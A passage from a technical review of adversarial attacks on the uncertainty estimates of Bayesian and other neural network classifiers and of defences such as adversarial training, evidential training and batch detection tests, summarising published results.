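At 0.005, or just over 1/255, the error rate had more than doubled. At 0.05, uncertainty was hardly better than random rejection at identifying errors, but the networks' overall accuracy was unchanged, so an operator who monitored only accuracy would not have noticed the attack.

The attacker has to know the true labels, or guess them well, to decide which way to move each image. The attacker also needs to query the target to check its labels. Increasing the number of dropout passes from 10 to 30 gave no protection, as the results barely changed.

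### Raising uncertainty to cause false alarms

About seven in ten of the images in that test were already classified correctly, so the attack mostly raised uncertainty. Ledda and colleagues call this an underconfidence attack and describe it as a threat to a system's *availability*, because users stop getting predictions they can act on. An overconfidence attack threatens the system's *integrity*. One of their examples is a medical system that marks uncertain scans for a doctor. An attacker who raises uncertainty on routine scans would waste the doctor's time without changing any diagnoses.

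False alarms can also help an attacker get real attacks through. Suppose a service receives 10,000 normal images a day and sends the most uncertain 1%, or 100 images, to a person to check. If an attacker pushes another 500 over the threshold, the person has about 600 to check. The service can raise the threshold to get back to 100, but it will then accept some attacked images that it would previously have caught.

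*Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* treats raising and lowering uncertainty as versions of one problem. The attacker chooses a target distribution over the classes, t, and looks for an image x′ within the budget that minimises

KL(t ‖ p̄(x′))

To raise uncertainty, the attacker makes all classes equally likely in t. To lower it, the attacker gives one class, c, a probability of 1, which reduces the expression to −ln p̄_c, the loss of an ordinary targeted attack on the averaged prediction. An attack that raises the averaged probability of a wrong class far enough therefore also lowers uncertainty, which helps to explain why plain PGD lowered entropy in earlier tests.

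The gradient is a ratio of two averages over the posterior, and estimating it from a few draws introduces bias. The researchers corrected this by combining estimates from different numbers of draws. They also tried a simpler attack that moved the average class probabilities towards chosen values.

Both attacks targeted a variational BNN with two hidden layers of ten units each. The network was trained on MNIST digits and tested on whether its entropy could separate them from notMNIST images of the letters A to J. The L2 budget was 0.5, or about 0.018 per pixel if spread evenly. With this budget, raising the digits' entropy made the BNN nearly useless for telling digits from letters. Lowering the letters' entropy was harder, but it also removed most of the difference in entropy. The attack on the whole distribution raised the digits' entropy more than the simpler attack did, while the two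 lowered the letters' entropy by about the same amount.

The three-draw example suggests why raising uncertainty is easier than lowering it. An attacker who wants high entropy can stop at the class boundary, while one who wants a confident error has to go well past it. The experiment does not isolate this effect because it raised entropy on digits and lowered it on letters. A direct comparison would start both attacks from the same digits.

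### Attackers with partial knowledge

The grey-box tests in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* use no images. The main test is on a BNN with three hidden units that predicts the quality of white wine from 11 chemical measurements. The attacker is a winery that slightly misreports the measurements to make a wine seem more valuable. The predicted value is about 1.4 with the true measurements, and the winery wants it to be 3.

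The table gives the typical distance from that target at a budget of 0.5. An attack with no effect would leave a distance of about 1.6.

| What the attacker knows | Distance from the target |
|---|---|
| Everything | Close to 0 |
| All the data, but not the architecture | Close to 0 |
| The 7 most predictive measurements | 0.43 |
| A third of the training data | 0.73 |
| The 7 least predictive measurements | 1.36 |

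In a second test, attackers tried to move the whole predictive distribution towards one with twice the mean and standard deviation. The researchers measured the remaining Kullback–Leibler divergence from that target. At the same budget, only the attacker who knew the seven least predictive measurements did much worse than one with full knowledge, leaving a divergence of 19.63.

This is weaker evidence about uncertainty than it seems. For two normal distributions with the same mean, doubling the standard deviation of one adds only 0.81 to the divergence. Most of a score such as 19.63 must therefore come from the difference in means, and an attacker could improve the score greatly without changing the standard deviation.

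A smaller test did isolate the spread, and no attack succeeded at any strength. It used simulated data with two input variables and a Bayesian linear regression. The attacker had a separate dataset from the same source, assumed a different prior, and tried to quadruple the variance of the prediction while keeping its mean the same. In this simple case, at least, knowing the defender's posterior made a large difference. An image classifier might behave differently, because its entropy depends directly on the class probabilities, which transferred images can change.

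### What a reliable detector would imply

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proved that a robust detector of attacked images can be turned into a robust classifier. Suppose a detector accepts an image x and labels it correctly, and either rejects or correctly labels every image within ε of x. Anyone with such a detector can build a classifier that labels x correctly under any attack of size up to ε/2.

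The classifier receives an attacked image x̂ and works as follows:

1. If the detector accepts x̂, return the detector's label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search within ε/2 of x̂ for an image that it accepts, and return the label of that image.

The search in the second step always succeeds, because the original image x is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. The search may find a different image, x′, but x′ is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x. The detector is reliable over that distance, so any image it accepts there has the correct label.

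The search also prevents this from being a practical defence. It requires solving an optimisation problem over every image near x̂, and no known method does this reliably for a neural network in a reasonable time. The theorem shows only that a robust classifier exists. Tramèr argues that this is still informative, because researchers know of no way to turn extra computation of this kind into robustness, and the evidence suggests that the main limit is a shortage of training data. The construction needs no more data than the detector did.

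The theorem gives a way to check whether a claimed detector is plausible. If a BNN on CIFAR-10 could reject or correctly classify 90% of images under any attack of 8/255, then a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255 would also have to exist. When Tramèr wrote, the best classifier trained without extra data reached about 79%. He examined 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed. It would be surprising if a BNN with ordinary training yielded such a classifier, given that PGD at 8/255 reduced Feng and colleagues' BNNs to about 5% accuracy.

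A converse theorem turns a classifier that is robust at ε/2 into a detector that is robust at ε, again by an impractical search. The detector rejects an image if any image within ε/2 of it gets a different label. It also rejects normal images on which the classifier is not robust, so its accuracy without an attack is no higher than the classifier's robust accuracy.

Under both theorems, rejecting an attacked image always counts as a success, so neither theorem limits false alarms. A system that also had to accept every altered image within ε of a normal one would need to classify them all correctly, which is ordinary robust classification at the full budget.

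Recent detectors that do not use Bayesian uncertainty have the same difficulty. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) trained a second network to check a classifier's predictions, using attacks designed to fool both. When attackers targeted the checker, 51% to 57% of successful adversarial images still got past it under an L∞ budget of 8/255. An L2 attack, which was not used in training, got past it about 95% of the time on two of the three datasets.

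### What access to the posterior adds

An attacker who has the network's weights can attack its uncertainty much more strongly at a small budget. Galil and El-Yaniv tested this on EfficientNet-B0, a deterministic ImageNet classifier, with a largest allowed change of 0.005. The average error rate on accepted images was 6.9% without an attack. It rose to 18.5% when the attacker used surrogates and to 55.3% when the attacker had the network's own gradients. The worst possible value at that network's accuracy is 55.8%, so the white-box attack almost completely reversed the network's ranking of its predictions.

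An attacker who has the weights does not have to use draws from the posterior. For dropout networks, Galil and El-Yaniv compared an attack on the entropy of many dropout passes with one on the confidence of a single pass with dropout off. The entropy attack was slightly more harmful at very small budgets, but the single-pass attack was much more harmful at larger ones. The comparison used a single gradient step, so attacking the entropy over many steps might narrow the gap.

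When Feng and colleagues attacked Smith and Gal's cats-and-dogs network with 40-step PGD, some of the gradients became very small. They got better results by first attacking the network with dropout off, then turning it back on and lowering the entropy for 40 steps. This reduced accuracy to 2% and fooled the detector. Dropout may be a special case, because a single pass with dropout off approximates the average prediction well. One set of weights from an HMC posterior may represent the other draws much less well.

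None of these studies attacked the same BNN's uncertainty in all three ways that matter for the comparison: with its posterior, with a surrogate BNN, and with queries alone. Feng and colleagues list transfer attacks by someone without the posterior as an open question, and Ledda and colleagues left black-box attacks for later work. The closest evidence on images is Carlini and Wagner's 15% increase in distortion, from one dropout network on MNIST.

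The query attack would be simple to set up against a service that returns averaged class probabilities. A random search could first find a change to the image that produces a wrong label, then keep only further changes that lower the entropy of the averaged probabilities without restoring the correct label. Using mutual information as the detector and keeping the individual draws secret would not stop this attack, because mutual information can never exceed that entropy.

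## Can training on attacks or added tests make the uncertainty dependable?

BNNs with ordinary training make confident errors under attack. Researchers have tried to prevent these errors by training on attacked images, or to catch them with a separate statistical test. Training on attacks clearly lowers the error rate, but its benefit to the uncertainty estimate is smaller and less well tested. A test that examines several images at once has still worked against an attacker who knew about it, although that attack was fairly weak.

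### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is the standard defence for ordinary networks. It looks for weights that keep the loss low even on the worst image within the budget:

minimise over w: Σᵢ max L(xᵢ + ηᵢ, yᵢ; w), with ‖ηᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every image

Training alternates between attacking the current network, usually with several steps of PGD, and adjusting the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images.

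To train a BNN this way, researchers usually put the attacked images into the loss that variational inference minimises:

KL(q(w) ‖ p(w)) − E_q[Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ + ηᵢ, w)]

At each step, the program draws weights from the current q, crafts ηᵢ against them, and updates the mean and standard deviation of every weight.

Liu and colleagues introduced this method in *Adv-BNN* in 2018. On CIFAR-10, they reported a 14% improvement in accuracy over ordinary adversarial training under PGD with an L∞ budget of 0.035. In a 2019 comment on the paper, Roland Zimmermann argued that the attack did not properly account for the random weights. Zimmermann adjusted the attack to do so and found no strong evidence that the Bayesian version was more robust. Uchendu and colleagues later found similarly that adversarially trained Bayesian and ordinary networks were about equally accurate on CIFAR-10 under attacks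 at the budget used in training.

### Which posterior does the network approximate?

Training on attacked images also changes what the BNN's uncertainty means. q moves towards the posterior for a dataset that includes the attacks, rather than towards p(w | D), and that dataset changes whenever q does because the program crafts new attacks against the updated q. Disagreement among draws from q then no longer measures what the original training data leave undetermined.

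Another problem arises if each setting of the weights faces its own worst-case attack. Suppose attacks within the budget can move a two-class network's probability for class A anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9, so its probability for class B ranges from 0.1 to 0.7. The worst case is 0.3 if the true label is A and 0.1 if it is B. These add up to 0.4, but the probabilities of all possible labels must add up to 1, so the worst-case values are not a likelihood, which Bayes' rule requires.

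*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* proves that Bayesian Adversarial Learning, a method Ye and Zhu published in 2018, does not sample from any valid posterior. The method alternates between drawing weights that fit the attacked images well and drawing attacked images that the weights fit badly. The first step requires a joint distribution whose probability falls as the loss rises, but the second requires one whose probability rises with the loss, and no single distribution does both.

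These objections are about how to interpret the uncertainty. A network that approximates no known posterior could still give useful warnings, and only an attack on those warnings can show whether they are useful.

### An attacker inside the likelihood

*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, from October 2025, also proposes a way to keep the training data fixed. It treats the attacker as a random channel that turns an image x into x′ with probability p(x′ | x, w). The probability of a label is then an average over everything the attacker might do:

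p(y | x, w) = ∫ p(y | x′, w) p(x′ | x, w) dx′

These probabilities add up to 1 over the labels, so Bayes' rule gives a valid posterior. It differs from the original posterior because the model now includes an attacker. Ordinary adversarial training is the limiting case with a single worst-case attack and a single set of weights.

The training procedure differs from this formula in two ways. First, it averages the logarithm of the true class's probability over the attacks instead of taking the logarithm of the average, which makes harmful attacks count for more than the model implies. Second, the program's attacks use the true label, while the channel in the formula depends only on the image and the weights, so the probabilities may again not add up to 1.

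The researchers tested the method on small convolutional BNNs trained on MNIST with variational inference. The L2 budget was 2 (about 0.07 per pixel if spread evenly), whereas the standard L∞ budget allows an L2 change of up to 8.4. In their most successful training recipe, they added only random noise to 40% of the images and attacked the rest with one gradient step before adding noise. These attacks used three losses, one based on entropy, and a budget of only 1.

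The table gives accuracy on normal images and under two white-box attacks. PGD took 50 steps.

| Training | Normal images | PGD | PGD+ (entropy-raising) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 96% | 6% | 53% |
| Standard adversarial training | 87% | 14% | 60% |
| One-step attacks plus noise | 96% | 67% | 84% |
| Mixture of attacks | 97% | 70% | 87% |

The mixture raised accuracy under PGD from 6% to 70% without reducing accuracy on normal images. Most of its advantage over standard adversarial training appears to come from the noise. Standard adversarial training and the recipe in the third row both used half normal images and half one-step attacks, but the recipe also added noise to the attacked images, which raised accuracy from 14% to 67%. Using several kinds of attack added only 3 points, which is within the variation between test sets.

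The 14% is also a weak baseline, because the adversarial training used one PGD step instead of the usual several. It left the network less accurate on normal images than the undefended BNN, so a better-tuned version might have closed much of the gap.

The same researchers tried a defence that works at prediction time. It compares the incoming image with 100 training images, estimates how likely an attacker would have been to turn each one into the incoming image, and averages the BNN's predictions on the training images, weighted by those likelihoods. The defence kept accuracy at 81% under PGD but lowered accuracy on normal images to 89%. Each MNIST prediction took about 2.5 seconds, compared with 1.6 milliseconds for the BNN alone. The paper does not specify whether PGD followed gradients through the comparison with the training images. If PGD attacked only the BNN, the 81% does not apply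 to an attacker who knows about the defence.

### Fewer errors, but probably still confident ones

The PGD+ attack in the table pushes the image towards a wrong label for 25 steps and raises the entropy for another 25, whereas Feng and colleagues' original attack ends by lowering the entropy. The PGD+ column is therefore not a test against confident errors. Raising the entropy pulls the image back towards the class boundary and often across it, which would explain why the undefended BNN classified 53% of the images correctly under PGD+ but only 6% under plain PGD.

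A separate test did include an attack that lowered entropy. The researchers mixed equal numbers of MNIST digits and FashionMNIST clothing, rejected the half with the highest entropy, and measured accuracy on the rest, called selective accuracy. The attacker used PGD+ to make digits look uncertain and another attack to make clothing look certain. BNNs trained on the mixture of attacks, or on attacks generated by a second neural network, had higher selective accuracy at every attack strength than those that relied on the comparison with training images. The paper reports these results as curves, not in a table.

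This attack was adaptive because it targeted the entropy that the rejection rule uses, but it only tested whether the BNN could tell digits from clothing. It did not include misclassified digits whose entropy the attacker had lowered, the case that matters most for detecting attacks on a digit classifier.

The reported losses give some indirect evidence about that case. Under 50-step PGD, the BNN trained on the mixture had an average loss (the negative logarithm of the true class's probability) of 2.88. If the loss on the 70% of images it classified correctly averaged about the same as on normal images (0.22), the loss on the other 30% must have averaged about 9.1, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.01% for the true class. The network could have divided the remaining probability among several wrong classes, which would keep entropy high. More likely, it gave most of it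 to one wrong class, so it was still confident in many of its errors, though it made far fewer of them.

The study includes no black-box tests. PGD with 50 steps did more damage than a single step, but a transfer attack would have been a useful further check for gradient masking.

### Training one network to give better uncertainty

Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, tried to improve accuracy and uncertainty together. Their method, evidential adversarial training, uses a single network that outputs an amount of evidence eₖ ≥ 0 for each class. Adding 1 to each amount gives αₖ = eₖ + 1, the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible lists of class probabilities. The average probability of class k is

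p̄ₖ = αₖ / S, where S = Σⱼ αⱼ

and a large S means that the distribution is concentrated around this average. With two classes, α = (9, 1) and α = (90, 10) both give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, but the second expresses much more certainty about them. The rejection rule in this study uses the entropy of the average, which is the same in both cases.

During training, PGD searches for the image within the budget that changes ln αₖ the most, and the network learns to reduce that change while still classifying normal images correctly. If no ln αₖ changes by more than ρ, no class probability can change by more than a factor of e^(2ρ), so the entropy can't change much either. Training encourages this stability but does not guarantee it on new images.

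Sournac and colleagues use "posterior" to mean the distribution over class probabilities, not over weights. The network has one fixed set of weights and makes one pass per image, so there are no predictions from different weight samples to compare.

They compared the method with several kinds of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, using a large 34-layer convolutional network. The table gives averages over three training runs for 100-step PGD with an L∞ budget of 8/255. AUROC here is the chance that a wrong prediction on an attacked image has higher uncertainty than a correct one. The earlier tests instead separated attacked images from normal ones.

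| Training | Accuracy, normal images | Accuracy, PGD | AUROC, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 85.11% | 54.42% | 77.69% |
| Standard, with weight perturbation | 85.28% | 57.77% | 76.50% |
| IKL-AT | 85.04% | 59.37% | 77.65% |
| Evidential | 88.16% | 58.67% | 79.06% |

Weight perturbation trains a network to withstand small harmful changes to its weights as well as to its images. IKL-AT trains an ordinary classifier to give similar outputs on normal and attacked images.

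Evidential training improved on standard adversarial training in every column, but it raised AUROC by only 1.4 points. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the gain was 2.1 points. Adding weight perturbation to standard training raised accuracy under attack by more than 3 points but lowered AUROC by about 1 point, so a network that makes fewer errors may not be any better at ranking them.

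Evidential training's accuracy gain over standard adversarial training also depends on its use of weight perturbation. In a test with more heavily altered training images, removing weight perturbation cut accuracy under AutoAttack from 56.2% to 50.0%, below the 52.2% that standard adversarial training reached with the same kind of images.

AutoAttack combines three white-box attacks with the black-box Square Attack. In the table's setting, accuracy under AutoAttack was 55.4% with evidential training and 51.6% with standard training. The AUROC was about 97% for both, with standard training very slightly ahead. The AUROC may be so much higher than under PGD because AutoAttack normally returns the original image if all its attacks fail. The correct predictions are then on unaltered images, which makes them easier to separate from the errors.

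All of these test attacks were designed only to change the predicted label. Training used PGD to find perturbations that caused large changes in the evidence, but the evaluation did not include an attack that lowered the entropy of misclassified images. The only black-box test in the main comparison was the Square Attack, and its results are not reported separately from the rest of AutoAttack.

### Testing a batch of images

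A defender who receives many images can test whether a group of them looks unusual without judging each one. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, compare a batch of incoming images with a reference set of normal images. The test works as follows:

1. Run each image through the classifier and record its features, the values that enter the last layer.
2. Measure how widely the features of each set are spread.
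3. Add slight random noise to each image 200 times and measure how its features vary.
4. Combine the differences between the batch and the reference set into one score.
5. Shuffle images between the two sets 100 times, recalculating the score each time. Flag the batch if its real score is higher than about 95% of the shuffled scores.

In the second step, the similarity of two images is exp(−d²/b²), where d is the distance between their features and b sets the scale. The spread is 1 minus the average similarity over all pairs, so a set of images with identical features has a spread of 0.

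The shuffling limits false alarms to 5% of normal batches if those batches come from the same source as the reference set. A new camera or a change in lighting could also trigger the test. The classifier is an ordinary network, so "uncertainty" in this method means the spread and instability of its features, not disagreement among posterior draws.

With plain PGD at an L∞ budget of 4/255 on CIFAR-10, the test detected essentially every batch of ten attacked images. Zhou and colleagues then gave the attacker full access to the classifier and the test. This attacker raised the classification loss while lowering the test's score. The table shows the share of batches detected when every image was attacked. Each attack targeted the measure in its row.

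| Measure | 10 images | 20 images | 30 images | 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread only | 18.6% | 32.6% | 41.6% | 61.4% |
| Response to noise only | 38.8% | 71.4% | 76.8% | 91.4% |
| Both combined | 81.8% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |

Combining the measures helped greatly, presumably because the attacker had to hide two signals at once. The combination did better against an adaptive attacker than most of the BNN detectors, but the attack took only five steps, each a fifth of the budget. A pixel could reach the edge of its allowed range only by moving in the same direction every time, which left little room to correct mistakes. The attack also subtracted the test's score from the classification loss without an adjustable weight. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack on the dropout detector failed because of a poorly chosen loss, so a stronger attack might do better here too.

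Attacked images are harder to detect when they are mixed with normal ones. Under plain PGD, the combined test detected 90% of 50-image batches in which 20 images were attacked, but only 35% of those in which 10 were. If one image in 1,000 is attacked, a batch of 50 usually contains none and almost never more than one, so the test would be of little use. It would also raise about 100 false alarms for every 100,000 normal images (2,000 batches). The test is better suited to an attacker who sends many altered images close together.

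Tramèr's theorem does not rule out this kind of test, because the theorem concerns detectors that judge one image at a time. After a batch is flagged, the defender must still work out which images to reject. Zhou and colleagues also report that their method did better than earlier batch tests against transfer attacks.

### What has improved

The clearest improvement is in the error rate. For BNNs on MNIST, training on a mixture of attacks cut the error rate from 94% to 30% under PGD with an L2 budget of 2. On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, evidential training lowered it by about 4 points compared with standard adversarial training.

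Ranking by uncertainty also improved slightly at that CIFAR-10 budget, but the network had no posterior over its weights and the attacks were designed only to change the label. The main evidence for adversarially trained BNNs is that they got better at distinguishing images of digits from images of clothing. Neither training study tested a defended network against Feng and colleagues' original version of PGD+.
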